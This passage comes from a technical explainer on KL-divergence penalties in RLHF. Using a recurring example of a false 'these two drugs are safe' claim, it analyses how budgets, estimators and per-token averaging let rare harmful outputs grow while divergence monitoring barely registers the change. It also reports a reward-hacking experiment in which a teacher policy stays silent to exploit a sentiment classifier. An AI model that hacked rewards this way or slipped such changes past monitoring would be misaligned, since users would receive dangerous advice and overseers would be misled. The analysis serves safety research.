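A KL budget also constrains a policy less when developers train in stages and use the latest policy as the new reference each time. Cohen and colleagues note that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The final policy's divergence from the original reference can therefore exceed the sum of the divergences at each stage. In the two-drug example, a first stage with a budget of one nat can raise the false claim from 1% to 36%. With that policy as the reference, a second one-nat stage can raise it to over 99%. The final policy is then about 4.6 nats from the original reference, although neither stage exceeded its budget. A single budget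 of two nats measured from the original reference would have allowed only 58%.

### From a budget to a price

Most training uses a price β instead of a fixed budget, so the amount of divergence depends on how much reward it brings. The slope of the two-outcome formula gives the nats needed for a small further rise in q:

extra nats per unit of q = ln( q/(1 − q) ) + ln( (1 − p)/p )

At q = p the slope is zero, so the first small increase in false answers is almost free. From then on each further increase takes more nats than the last. When all the answers in each group score alike, the best policy raises q until β times the slope equals the reward gap. At q = 50% the first logarithm is zero, which leaves a simple threshold. The false claim becomes the majority answer when

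reward gap / β > ln( (1 − p)/p )

For the two drugs, the right-hand side is ln 99, or about 4.6. The ratio in the earlier example was 4, slightly below that, and the false share was 35.5%. If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.46 raises the false claim's share to 50%, and a gap of 0.68 raises it to 90%. Adding β · ln(q/(1 − q)) to the gap for 50% gives the gap needed for any other share q.

The Bradley–Terry model, which is widely used to train reward models, helps show whether 0.46 is a large gap. As Shapira and colleagues describe, it converts a difference in reward into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. A gap of zero means an even split, and a gap of 0.46 means that people prefer the false answer 61% of the time. The last column of the next table shows this conversion, on the assumption that developers don't rescale the rewards afterwards.

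| Reference makes the false claim | Gap for 50% false, at β = 0.1 | Gap for 90% false, at β = 0.1 | Preference for the false answer that yields 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 61% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 67% |
| 1 time in a million | 1.38 | 1.60 | 80% |
| 1 time in a billion | 2.07 | 2.29 | 89% |

At this β, a modest preference for the error among the judges is therefore enough to take it from 1% of answers to the majority. The change is also abrupt, since the error's share climbs from 10% to 90% as the gap increases by 4.4 × β (0.44 here), however rare the error was to begin with.

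Dymetman rearranges the same relation to find the β that produces a chosen share of rewarded answers. A share of 90% requires a gap-to-β ratio of 4.4 if the reference starts at 10%, and 2.2 if it starts at 50%. β alone is therefore a poor guide to what the policy will do, and Dymetman considers the target share easier to interpret. To choose β from a target share, a developer has to estimate p by checking a sample of the reference's answers. That is straightforward when a program can recognise the event, but not for a persuasive falsehood, which the judge in training can't detect.

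### Competition for the budget

A policy usually has more than one way to raise its reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes much of the research on RLHF as the study of how to spend a KL budget, and a policy may use most of that budget to change tone, length or layout. Whether these changes leave less room for the falsehood depends on whether developers cap the total KL or set a fixed penalty per nat.

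Suppose the judge also rewards a warm tone, which the reference uses in 10% of its answers, equally often with the false claim and with the warning. Warmth increases the reward as much as the false claim does, and an answer with both gets both increases. With a cap of 3.82 nats, the false claim could reach 90% if the judge rewarded nothing else. When the judge rewards both, the best policy uses about 1.91 nats for each change, which raises warmth to 93% and the false claim to only 56%.

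At a fixed β, the tone and the claim no longer compete for divergence. The tilt has a separate factor for each, and because tone and claim are independent in the reference, the share of false answers is the same as if the judge's score did not depend on warmth. The total divergence rises because both the tone and the claim shift. A cap on the total gives some protection because it raises the effective penalty per nat. In this example, β has to be 40% higher to keep the total at 3.82 when the judge also rewards warmth.

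Mutually exclusive answers compete even when β is fixed, because their shares must add up to 100%. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.68 would ordinarily make 90% of answers false. But if one in ten of the reference's answers is an especially clear warning that scores as highly as the false claim, the tilt multiplies both by the same factor. The clear warning starts out ten times as common as the false claim and stays so, ending at about 90% of answers against 9%. A judge can therefore overrate a falsehood without making it the usual answer, as long as it scores a true answer that the reference produces more often just as highly.

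A cap may also cover many prompts at once. In their work on *ARES*, a method for training models that reason about text and images, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) prove that a cap on the average divergence over prompts also has a matching penalty coefficient β. Unless β is zero, the best policy's average divergence equals the cap. The policy need not spread this divergence evenly across prompts. If one prompt in a hundred asks about the two drugs and the policy matches the reference on the other ninety-nine, always making the false claim adds only 0.046 nats to the average.

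### When the calculation fails

The formula requires p to be above zero. Language models meet that condition, and even their very rare outputs have measurable probabilities. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probabilities of more than 300 rare events in two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Some had a probability of one in a billion.

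The reward gap also has to be positive. The tilt leaves the false claim as rare as before if the gap is zero, and makes it rarer if the gap is negative. Shapira and colleagues stress that optimisation amplifies an existing bias in the reward rather than creating one.

Even when both conditions hold, training may never sample a falsehood that appears in only about one in a million answers. Yang's team had the same difficulty. Nearly every text they sampled lacked the event they were looking for, so they trained a copy of the model on a separate score, computed from quantities such as token probabilities, which can guide the model towards an event before it has ever occurred. The training also penalised divergence from the original. In the smaller model, 128 samples from the altered copy were enough to estimate the probability of events rarer than one in ten million, with an average 95th-percentile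 error of 1.2 orders of magnitude. The original model would almost never have produced such an event in 128 attempts.

Training a model's weights can therefore lead it to extremely rare outputs if something guides the training towards them. A judge's reward could do this for a false claim if answers closer to the claim score higher, for instance if the judge prefers a slightly reassuring answer to a cautious one. If the judge rewards only the finished claim, the policy has nothing to learn from until it happens to produce one. This is a minor obstacle when 1% of answers are false, since a few hundred answers will usually include several false ones. The bottom rows of the tables are better read as what a KL budget permits than as forecasts.

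A trained policy may also need more nats than the minimum because its network can't represent the tilt. Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three and earns a reward of 1 when the first and last tokens match. Each token depends only on the one before it, so the last token can't depend directly on the first. The reference earns the reward about 35% of the time, so a policy could always earn it with a divergence of 1.05 nats. This model can't learn that policy. With a gap-to-β ratio of 10, it produces a single sequence 97% of the time, although nine sequences would earn the reward. If the 27 possible sequences were equally likely under the reference, always producing one of them would have a divergence of 3.30 nats. For a real model with a measured divergence, the budget table therefore gives an upper limit on the share of false answers,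 and the actual share may be well below it.

### The same nats can buy a rare truth

The two-outcome formula is the same for true and false answers. In Dymetman's analysis, the rewarded event is a correct answer, and training aims to make it more common. If a reference model repeats a popular misconception 99% of the time and corrects it 1% of the time, 1.61 nats can raise the correction to half of all answers, and 3.82 nats can raise it to 90%. A budget too small to allow the persuasive falsehood would also prevent this improvement.

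Making a policy honest takes far fewer nats when the truth is already the usual answer. Removing the false claim about the two drugs takes 0.01 nats, because the reference gives the warning 99% of the time. With the same 0.01 nats, a policy trained by a judge who prefers the false claim could make that claim at most 2.7% of the time, up from 1%.

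## Why does a long answer make the change look small?

Raising the false claim about the two drugs from 1% to 90% of answers takes 3.82 nats, or 0.0064 nats per token when averaged over the answer's 600 tokens. The average is small because it combines one very large change with 599 tokens at which nothing may have changed.

### Adding up the tokens

Because token probabilities multiply, the logarithm of the ratio between policy and reference is a sum with one term per token. Averaging over the policy's answers gives the *chain rule* for KL divergence, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write in this form:

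KL(policy ‖ reference) = E[ Σ KL( policy's next token ‖ reference's next token ) ]

The sum runs over the positions in an answer, and E is the average over answers written by the policy. At each position, the formula compares how the two models would continue the text the policy has written so far.

Suppose an answer reaches the words "these two drugs are", and the next token is either "safe" or "dangerous". The reference model gives "safe" a probability of 1% and the policy gives it 90%, so this token has a divergence of 3.82 nats. If the two models give the same probabilities everywhere else, the other 599 tokens each have a divergence of zero.

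The rest of the answer can still look very different. After "safe", it might suggest taking both drugs with breakfast, and after "dangerous", ringing the doctor. The breakfast advice then appears in 90% of the policy's answers and 1% of the reference's. It adds nothing to the divergence, because the reference is just as likely to give that advice after "safe".

The models can also diverge before the claim. If the reference's false answers usually open with "Good news", the tilted policy will use that opening more often, and part of the divergence will fall on the first few tokens, though the total will still be 3.82 nats.

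Later text does add to the total divergence if the reference would often have corrected itself. Suppose the reference still writes "safe" in 1% of answers but retracts the claim later in nine out of ten of them, so only 0.1% of its answers leave the false claim uncorrected. A policy that leaves it uncorrected in 90% of answers must also suppress the corrections, which raises the minimum divergence from 3.82 to 5.89 nats. The average is still below 0.01 nats per token.

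Real training need not put so much of the divergence on one token, and researchers have measured how far it does.

### Three averages

KL divergence is by definition an average over answers, and the training objective also averages over prompts. Averaging over tokens is a separate choice, made in the code or in the reporting. The table applies all three averages to the drug example, assuming the policy matches the reference on the other 99 of 100 prompts.

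| Quantity | Calculation | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of one false answer | ln(0.90 / 0.01) | 4.50 |
| Log-ratio of one true answer | ln(0.10 / 0.99) | −2.29 |
| Average over answers | 0.9 × 4.50 + 0.1 × (−2.29) | 3.82 |
| Also averaged over 600 tokens | 3.82 / 600 | 0.0064 |
| Also averaged over 100 prompts | 0.0064 / 100 | 0.000064 |

The average over answers most understates the change in the false ones when the false claim is still uncommon. If the policy makes the claim 10% of the time, up from 1% in the reference model, each false answer has a log-ratio of 2.30 nats, but the average over all answers is only 0.14 nats.

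Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that for tasks such as dialogue, researchers report the average divergence over a collection of prompts. This average can hide a complete reversal on a few of them. Suppose that on 1% of prompts, a falsehood goes from appearing in 0.1% of answers to appearing in all of them, and the other prompts don't change. The divergence is 6.9 nats on each reversed prompt, but the average over all prompts is only 0.069 nats. The average could be the same if the falsehood rose from 0.1% to 2.9% of answers on every prompt. Someone who asks one of the reversed questions would always get the falsehood from the first model, but only 2.9% of the time from the second.

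### Does length lower the price?

With a fixed β on the summed divergence, the length of the answer doesn't affect the penalty for the change. At a β of 0.25, the 3.82 nats reduce the objective by 0.96, whether the claim appears in a 20-token reply or a 6,000-token report.

If the budget is set per token, the total allowance grows with the length of the answer. The next table shows the highest share of false answers that any policy can reach under a cap of 0.001 nats per token.

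| Answer length in tokens | Total budget in nats | From 1 false answer in 100 | From 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 8% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 36% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 77% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100% | 76% |

The extra text can be padding. It enlarges the budget even if the policy writes it exactly as the reference would, and the policy can then use the whole budget on the crucial claim. (Cohen and colleagues tested the effect of episode length by experiment.)

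Dividing only the KL term by answer length weakens the KL penalty. With a reward gap of 1 and a β of 10 on the summed divergence, the best policy makes the false claim in 1.1% of answers. If the program divides the divergence by 600 and leaves the reward alone, the effective β is 0.017 and practically every answer is false. To get the same policy as a β of 0.25 on the sum, the developer would have to set β to 150. If the program also divides the reward by 600, the ratio between the two terms stays the same, and so does the best policy. This holds exactly when all answers have the same length. When lengths vary, the division also gives short answers more weight in training.

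PPO-style training applies the KL penalty token by token, but it subtracts the full sum of those penalties when it scores the answer. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) write this score as the total reward minus β times the sum of the token penalties. The example code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also sums the log-probabilities over the whole answer before it compares the two models.

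GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, instead of subtracting it from the reward. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) and *ShorterBetter* (2025) both give a GRPO formula that divides the reward term and the KL term by the answer's length. *DeepTool* (2026) divides both terms by the total number of tokens in the group of sampled answers.

In these formulas, length doesn't change the balance between the reward and the KL penalty on a given token. GRPO assigns every token the same *advantage*, a measure of how the whole answer's reward compares with the rest of its group. Training follows the gradient, which is the effect of a small change in the model's weights on the objective. In the gradient, the word "safe" has one advantage term that raises its probability and one KL term that lowers it, and the formula divides both by 600. Length can still seem to shrink only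 the penalty, because averaging 600 identical advantages gives the same number back, while averaging 600 divergences, nearly all of them zero, gives a tiny one.

Shah and colleagues write the formula differently, with the KL term outside the division by length. Taken literally, their version would make the penalty 600 times stronger relative to the reward on a 600-token answer. Readers have to check the code to find the actual penalty per nat.

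### Estimating the divergence from samples

No program can sum over every possible answer, so training estimates the divergence from sampled answers. Three common estimators, called K1, K2 and K3, come from a blog post by the researcher John Schulman. Each is a function of x, the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a sampled token to the reference's. The table applies them to the word "safe" or "dangerous" when the policy makes the false claim 90% of the time.

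| Estimator | Formula | If the sample is false | If the sample is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | x | 4.50 | −2.29 | 3.82 |
| K2 | x²/2 | 10.12 | 2.63 | 9.37 |
| K3 | exp(−x) − 1 + x | 3.51 | 6.61 | 3.82 |

K1 and K3 are correct on average, but K2 is accurate only when the two models are close. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI used K1 to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, and DeepSeekMath used K3.

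An estimator that is correct on average can still miss a rare, large term. Suppose the policy makes the false claim in 10% of answers, so the true divergence is 0.14 nats. A batch of eight answers contains no false claim 43% of the time. For such a batch, K1 gives −0.10, which is impossible for a divergence, and K3 gives 0.005. If the batch contains one false claim, both give about 0.2. Batches can also miss rare prompts. If training has reversed the answer to one prompt in a hundred, 53% of batches of 64 prompts contain no affected prompt, and the divergence reported for them does not reflect the change.

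K3 has the opposite problem with answers that the policy has almost stopped giving. If the policy warns about the drugs in only 0.1% of its answers, K3 is 3.6 for a false answer and 982 for a warning. The true divergence is 4.6 nats, but a batch of 100 answers with one warning gives an estimate above 13. Amini and colleagues show that the variance of K3 can be unbounded. The exponential in K3 can become enormous for whole answers, so *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses K2.

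Some programs limit extreme values instead. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) clips each token's log-ratio to between −20 and 20. At 20, one model gives the token 485 million times as much probability as the other. The false claim's 4.50 is within this range, so clipping would not change it.

Amini and colleagues propose a better estimate, which uses every token in the vocabulary to compute the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled answer. In the drug example, any answer that reaches "these two drugs are" then contributes the full 3.82 nats, whichever word comes next. When they compared GPT-2, a small language model, before and after training it to write positive film reviews, the method substantially reduced the variance of the estimate. Storing a probability for every token takes a lot of memory, so Zhang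 and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, compute the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens and estimate the rest from a sample. Neither method helps if the batch contains no question about the drugs.

### Estimates that enforce a different penalty

Changing the model's weights affects the divergence by changing both the log-ratio of each answer and which answers the policy samples. Tang and Munos point out that differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect, which is why the gradient is biased in many GRPO programs. With K1 in the loss, the resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. With K3 in the loss, as in GRPO, the gradient is that of KL(reference ‖ policy), the divergence in the opposite direction.

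The direction of the KL divergence matters a lot when a falsehood is rare under the reference. KL(reference ‖ policy) weights each answer by how often the reference gives it, so making a rare answer common adds almost nothing by itself. The penalty grows mainly when the policy stops giving the reference's usual answer. Raising a claim from one in a million to 90% of answers takes 12.1 nats under the more common KL(policy ‖ reference), but only 2.3 under KL(reference ‖ policy).

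Tang and Munos give a formula for the best policy under this other penalty. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* gives one for when GRPO also divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. At a β of 0.25 and a reward gap of 1, these formulas give the following shares of false answers.

| Penalty | From 1 false answer in 100 | From 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| KL(policy ‖ reference) | 35.5% | 0.005% |
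| KL(reference ‖ policy) | 75% | 75% |
| KL(reference ‖ policy), with GRPO's rescaled rewards in large groups | 94% | 94% |

Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation weakens the penalty because it is equivalent to multiplying β by that standard deviation. When 1% of answers are false and the reward gap is 1, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the effective β is a tenth of the stated one. The size of the gap cancels out, so a judge who prefers the false claim by 0.01 has the same effect as one who prefers it by 1. With β at 0.04, the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library when the GRPO analysis appeared, the higher-scoring of two answers ends up with at least 99.8% of the probability.

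These figures describe where training would settle, but training can't get there from a probability of one in a million unless it samples the claim at some point. In practice, the direction of the KL divergence may also matter less than the table suggests. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a β of 0.001, and the K3 version reached about the same reward as the correct version at a given divergence. They suggest that this is because the two directions nearly coincide when the policy is close to the reference. That explanation applies better to many small shifts than to one rare answer becoming common. When they instead trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, and the two started far apart, the K3 version made little progress.

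Shah and colleagues compared K1 and K3 in two language models trained on mathematics problems. Subtracting K1 from the reward, the only one of their four main set-ups with a correct gradient, gave the best results. At a β of 0.05, it outperformed using K3 in the loss by 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for one model, and by 16% and 4% for the other. Subtracting K3 from the reward made training collapse. One possible reason can be seen in the drug example, where K3 is 6.61 for the honest warning and 3.51 for the false claim, so subtracting it penalises the warning more.

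A program can also apply the correct gradient to each token separately and still omit part of the penalty. Zhang and Ba explain that the sequence-level gradient penalises each token for the divergence that follows it, while the token-level gradient penalises it only for its own. This makes no difference if the reference would have continued consistently after the false claim. If the reference would have corrected the claim, the token-level gradient doesn't penalise the word "safe" for the divergence that arises later, when the policy suppresses those corrections. Zhang and Ba recommend the token-level version for reasoning tasks, where answers are long and rewards are reliable, but the reward isn't reliable when the judge can't recognise the false claim.

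### Which recipes keep the penalty?

*DeepTool* sets β to zero, as do the recipes for GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax. *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of small reasoning models, uses a β of 0.0001 with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. If the penalty is on the summed divergence, a divergence of 10 nats lowers the objective by 0.001, while a correct answer earns a reward of 1.

Other recipes keep a larger penalty. Lambert lists a fixed β of 0.05 for open-instruct, an open-source training program. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty by subject and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. It also corrects K3 so that the gradient is unbiased, which removes the reversed direction described above.

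One reason for dropping the penalty is that it slows learning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* measured how much of its earlier training a model forgot while learning mathematics. A stronger KL penalty reduced the forgetting but also greatly reduced the gains in mathematics. Mixing earlier training data into the reinforcement learning avoided the forgetting while preserving the gains in mathematics.

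Some developers keep the penalty but update the reference during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with the latest policy, because training runs for thousands of steps and the policy can end up far from where it began. Zhang and Ba use a running average of the policy's own weights as the reference. When they combined this with their method of estimating the divergence, a small model scored 53.9% on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 50.8% for GRPO. As with training in stages, a penalty with a changing reference doesn't cap the distance from the original model. Lambert describes a related shift in recipes for tool use, which limit how far the policy drifts from the version that generated the training answers. That version also changes during training.

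Total divergences are harder to find than values of β, and neither can be calculated from the other without the rewards. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) notes that the same β produces different divergences in models of different sizes. The study therefore adjusts β during training to hold the divergence at 0.15, which gave median values of β between 0.09 and 0.20 for one 8-billion-parameter model. What this target allows depends on whether it is a total per answer or an average per token. A total of 0.15 nats would let the probability of the false claim about the drugs rise from 1% to about 10%, while an average of 0.15 nats per token would come to 90 nats over 600 tokens, more than enough for any change discussed so far. Ziegler and colleagues' early targets of 6 and 10 nats were totals.

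Developers also watch the divergence when they don't penalise it. Lambert shows a run of the OLMo-2-7B model with β at zero, where the divergence rises and then fluctuates while the reward climbs, and calls this a healthy pattern. He says a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model. Watching for one helps catch a collapse into nonsense, but reversing a claim about two drugs would add far too little divergence to be noticed this way.

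### The same nats for a rewording and a reversal

Suppose the reference calls the drug combination "dangerous" in 99% of its warnings and "hazardous" in 1%. A policy that uses "hazardous" in 90% of its warnings has a divergence of 3.82 nats on that word, although its advice is the same. A policy that changes "dangerous" to "safe" in 90% of answers, when the reference says "safe" in 1%, has the same divergence, but its advice may put the person in hospital.

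*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a similar problem with a picture of a small cat. The reference model usually outputs "cat", one trained policy outputs "kitten" and another outputs "table". KL divergence doesn't account for "kitten" being much closer in meaning to "cat" than "table" is. The paper replaces KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has moved between tokens and how far apart those tokens are in meaning. In its experiments, models trained this way gave better responses than models trained with a KL penalty.

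However, words can be similar in meaning and still have very different consequences. "Safe" and "unsafe" appear in much the same contexts, so a measure based on how models represent words could place them close together. Swapping one for the other would then count as a smaller change than choosing an unusual but harmless word.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a related criticism, that a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but treats every direction alike. In its tests on a small model that writes summaries, raising β kept the policy closer to the reference but left it less room to explore. The paper's method suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable. That could help with the mistake about drug interactions if the reward model's unreliability there were detectable, but it wouldn't distinguish that mistake from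 an equally uncertain one about film trivia. A penalty that penalized the dangerous mistake more heavily would need information that neither model's probabilities provide, such as which sentence the person will act on.

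## Do trained policies spend their KL on a few decisions?

The two-drug example assumes that a single word accounts for all of the divergence. Trained policies show a similar pattern. Researchers who compare them with their references token by token usually find large differences at a small share of positions, and swapping the tokens at those positions can change how well the model performs. Cohen and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this pattern under an explicit KL budget.

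### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to write the teacher's lines in a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference for the teacher. Each time the student finished a reply, a small classifier scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens, so shorter turns left room for more rewards.

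The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token. Once the policy found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the policy never learned anything. So they built a cap into the network. Before each token, the network outputs the fraction of the remaining budget to use. The program then blends the network's proposed distribution with the reference's until the divergence matches that amount. The total budget for the conversation was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

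With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single spacing between turns, which fitted more of these rewards into the conversation. Both changes used many nats at the start and very few afterwards. After several blank turns, the reference model, Mixtral, predicts another blank turn, so the policy no longer has to depart from it to stay silent. With 10 nats, the policy couldn't change the spacing or stay silent reliably, but it used almost all of its budget trying and partly succeeded.

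The network's design explains some of the early spending. At the start of training, the target for each token was a sixteenth of the remaining budget, so a policy that always met the target would use half its budget within about 11 tokens. But training could change that fraction, and the design doesn't explain why the silence continued when little of the budget was left.

The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the teacher with the smaller budget, counting the reference as a budget of zero.

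| Comparison | Smaller budget judged "better" | Smaller budget judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Reference and 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats and 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy always produce a behaviour that the reference produces in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen's team doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, Mixtral overestimates how often people behave this way, and a policy within 10 nats of Mixtral can be more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral learned to predict.

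The policy's empty replies exploited a classifier that gives blank text a middling score. This is reward hacking but not deception, because an empty reply states nothing false and the reward didn't depend on anyone forming a false belief.

KL could still follow the same pattern for a false claim. Later replies that repeat the falsehood would add few nats if the reference stays consistent with what the policy has already said, just as the breakfast advice adds few after "safe" in the drug example.

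### The same budget over a longer conversation

Cohen and colleagues then trained the policies further on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets. This halved the average divergence per token, counted over the whole transcript, from 0.078 to 0.039 nats for the 20-nat policy.

In longer conversations, the share of empty teacher replies stayed about the same with 10 nats of KL and rose with 20. It should have fallen if the average KL per token determined how different a policy looks. A longer conversation leaves more text after the switch to silence, and staying silent adds almost no KL. The researchers conclude that people who fine-tune language models should think about total KL rather than KL per token.

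The experiment also includes two policies with the same average KL budget, 0.039 nats per token. One has 10 nats over 256 tokens and the other has 20 nats over 512 tokens. The policy with the larger total budget gave empty replies more often.

The evidence comes from few runs, with one reference and one reward. The researchers trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others. The result therefore shows what a well-optimised policy can do with a KL budget, but is weaker evidence of how reliably training finds such a strategy.

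### A theorem about careful imitators

Mixtral assigns some probability to a teacher staying silent, even if real teachers almost never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator would also assign some probability to actions that the people it imitates would almost never take, however trustworthy those people are.

The imitator in the theorem considers every computer program that could be generating the people's actions. It first gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes more actions. This procedure is called Solomonoff induction.

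If an event has never happened before, each program that predicts the people's actions has a slightly longer version that makes the same predictions until the event occurs. After that, the longer version predicts actions that would earn nearly the highest possible reward. No past observation can favour the shorter program, because the two have always made the same predictions. If the longer version needs Δ extra bits, the longer programs together keep at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight.

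A policy that switches to reward-seeking when the event occurs therefore has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits, or 0.69 × Δ nats. If Δ were 20, the bound would be 13.9 nats, the same as for the twenty coin tosses in the earlier example.

The number of extra bits depends on how briefly a program can describe the event, the reward and the level of reward the policy aims for, not on how long the policy acts after the event. More training data helps only because simple events stop being new, so the remaining new ones take longer to describe. Cohen's team prove that this improvement is extremely slow, and compare it to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets. A policy could also imitate the reference until such an event, keeping its full KL budget for when the reference offers least protection.

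The theorem rests on strong idealisations. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator, although it was trained on a similar objective. The bound may also be loose in practice. If the extra instructions took 100 bytes, the bound would be 555 nats, far more than either budget in the experiment. But the theorem covers everything a policy does over its lifetime, and a cap of 6 nats per answer adds up to 555 nats after 93 answers.

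The experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows that a reference can allow a simple behaviour that people rarely show, and that training can find and amplify it. It doesn't show that the highest-scoring policies are generally simple, because silence would be simple whatever reward it earned. The researchers acknowledge this and say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure. They propose a more cautious imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.

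The theorem adds little for the two drugs, because the reference already makes the false claim 1% of the time. It matters more for unfamiliar questions, such as one about a newly approved drug, where a careful imitator must assign some probability to a reassuring answer.

### How many tokens change?

Most recent measurements come from models trained on mathematics problems, with a program checking their final answers. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team studied two policies trained from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. One used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and a looser limit on how much each update can raise a token's probability. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with stricter limits. Each policy wrote 32 answers to every problem in AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition. At each position, the team compared the policy's next-token probabilities with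 the base model's.

The two sets of probabilities were nearly the same at more than 98% of token positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO, even though DAPO had no KL penalty. As training went on, the largest differences grew faster than the typical ones, and the change became more concentrated.

These percentages are based on the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* rather than the KL divergence. It averages the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint of the two, and never exceeds 0.69 nats. Raising the probability of the false claim about the drugs from 1% to 90% gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.50 nats and a KL divergence of 3.8 nats. If the probability starts at one in a million instead, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.53 nats and the KL divergence is 12.1 nats. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore good for counting the positions that changed, but it depends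 little on how improbable the promoted tokens were.

Jensen–Shannon divergence can also be low for a change that matters. If the probability of the false claim rises from 1% to 10%, the divergence is only 0.02, below the team's threshold of 0.1 for a high-divergence position. That rise would not register in the team's main figures, which include only the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. The overall pattern of sparse changes still held when the team estimated the full distributions.

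Small differences can also add up over a long answer. The Qwen team prove a bound for a mixture of the two models that uses the trained policy only at tokens where the KL exceeds a threshold. The mixture's divergence from the trained policy is at most the threshold times the average number of tokens where it uses the other model. With a threshold of 0.01 nats and an average of 1,000 such tokens, the bound is 10 nats. The team expect the true value to be far lower when the models are close, but counting changed positions can't confirm this.

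*What Broke & Why* measures concentration more directly, using the change in each token's log-probability in a mathematics answer. The 5% of tokens that changed most accounted for 49.9% of the total change, and the top 10% accounted for 70.3%. The change was less concentrated than in the drug example, since the other 90% of tokens still accounted for almost 30% of it.

### Swapping tokens between the models

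To test whether the changed tokens matter, the Qwen team let one model write an answer and inserted tokens from the other wherever the two differed strongly. Once the insertions reached a set limit, the first model finished alone. In the forward test, the base model wrote the answer and the trained policy supplied the insertions. The reverse test swapped the roles. The table gives the average number of tokens that actually changed per answer by the time the writing model's accuracy roughly reached the other model's level.

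| Problems and trained policy | Tokens swapped into the base model's answer | Accuracy | Tokens swapped into the trained policy's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 | 8.2% to over 25% | 29 | 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 | 8.2% to over 44% | 173 | 44.8% to under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 | 5.3% to over 14% | 31 | 12.7% to under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 | 5% to over 33% | 181 | 32% to under 4.5% |

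For SimpleRL on the 2024 problems, the swaps changed about 4% of tokens in the forward direction and 5% in reverse. The base model wrote the rest of its answer, so it could already produce most of a successful solution once a few tokens were swapped. Many of the tokens that ruined the trained policy's answers looked reasonable and might have seemed interchangeable with the originals.

Accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more swaps. In most answers, no single token decided the result, and DAPO's larger gains needed hundreds of swaps. A mathematics solution can go wrong at many points, whereas the advice about the two drugs depends on one choice. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a small share of tokens can decide the outcome, but not the assumption that one token is enough.

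Which tokens are replaced matters more than how many. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) tested this by replacing some of a base model's tokens with those of a stronger reasoning model. Replacing about 4% of tokens, at the positions where the two models' predictions differed most, worked better than replacing a random 25% or the first 25% of the answer.

One result in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* is weaker evidence than it looks. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had models always write their most likely token, and replaced the base model's choice with the trained policy's wherever the two differed. The combined model matched the policy's accuracy exactly, but this was guaranteed because the replacement rule makes it write exactly what the policy would have written.

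In another, more informative test, they used the trained policy's tokens only where the base model was uncertain, without checking whether the two models disagreed. That was enough to match one 7-billion-parameter policy and come close to another.

### Openings and later choices

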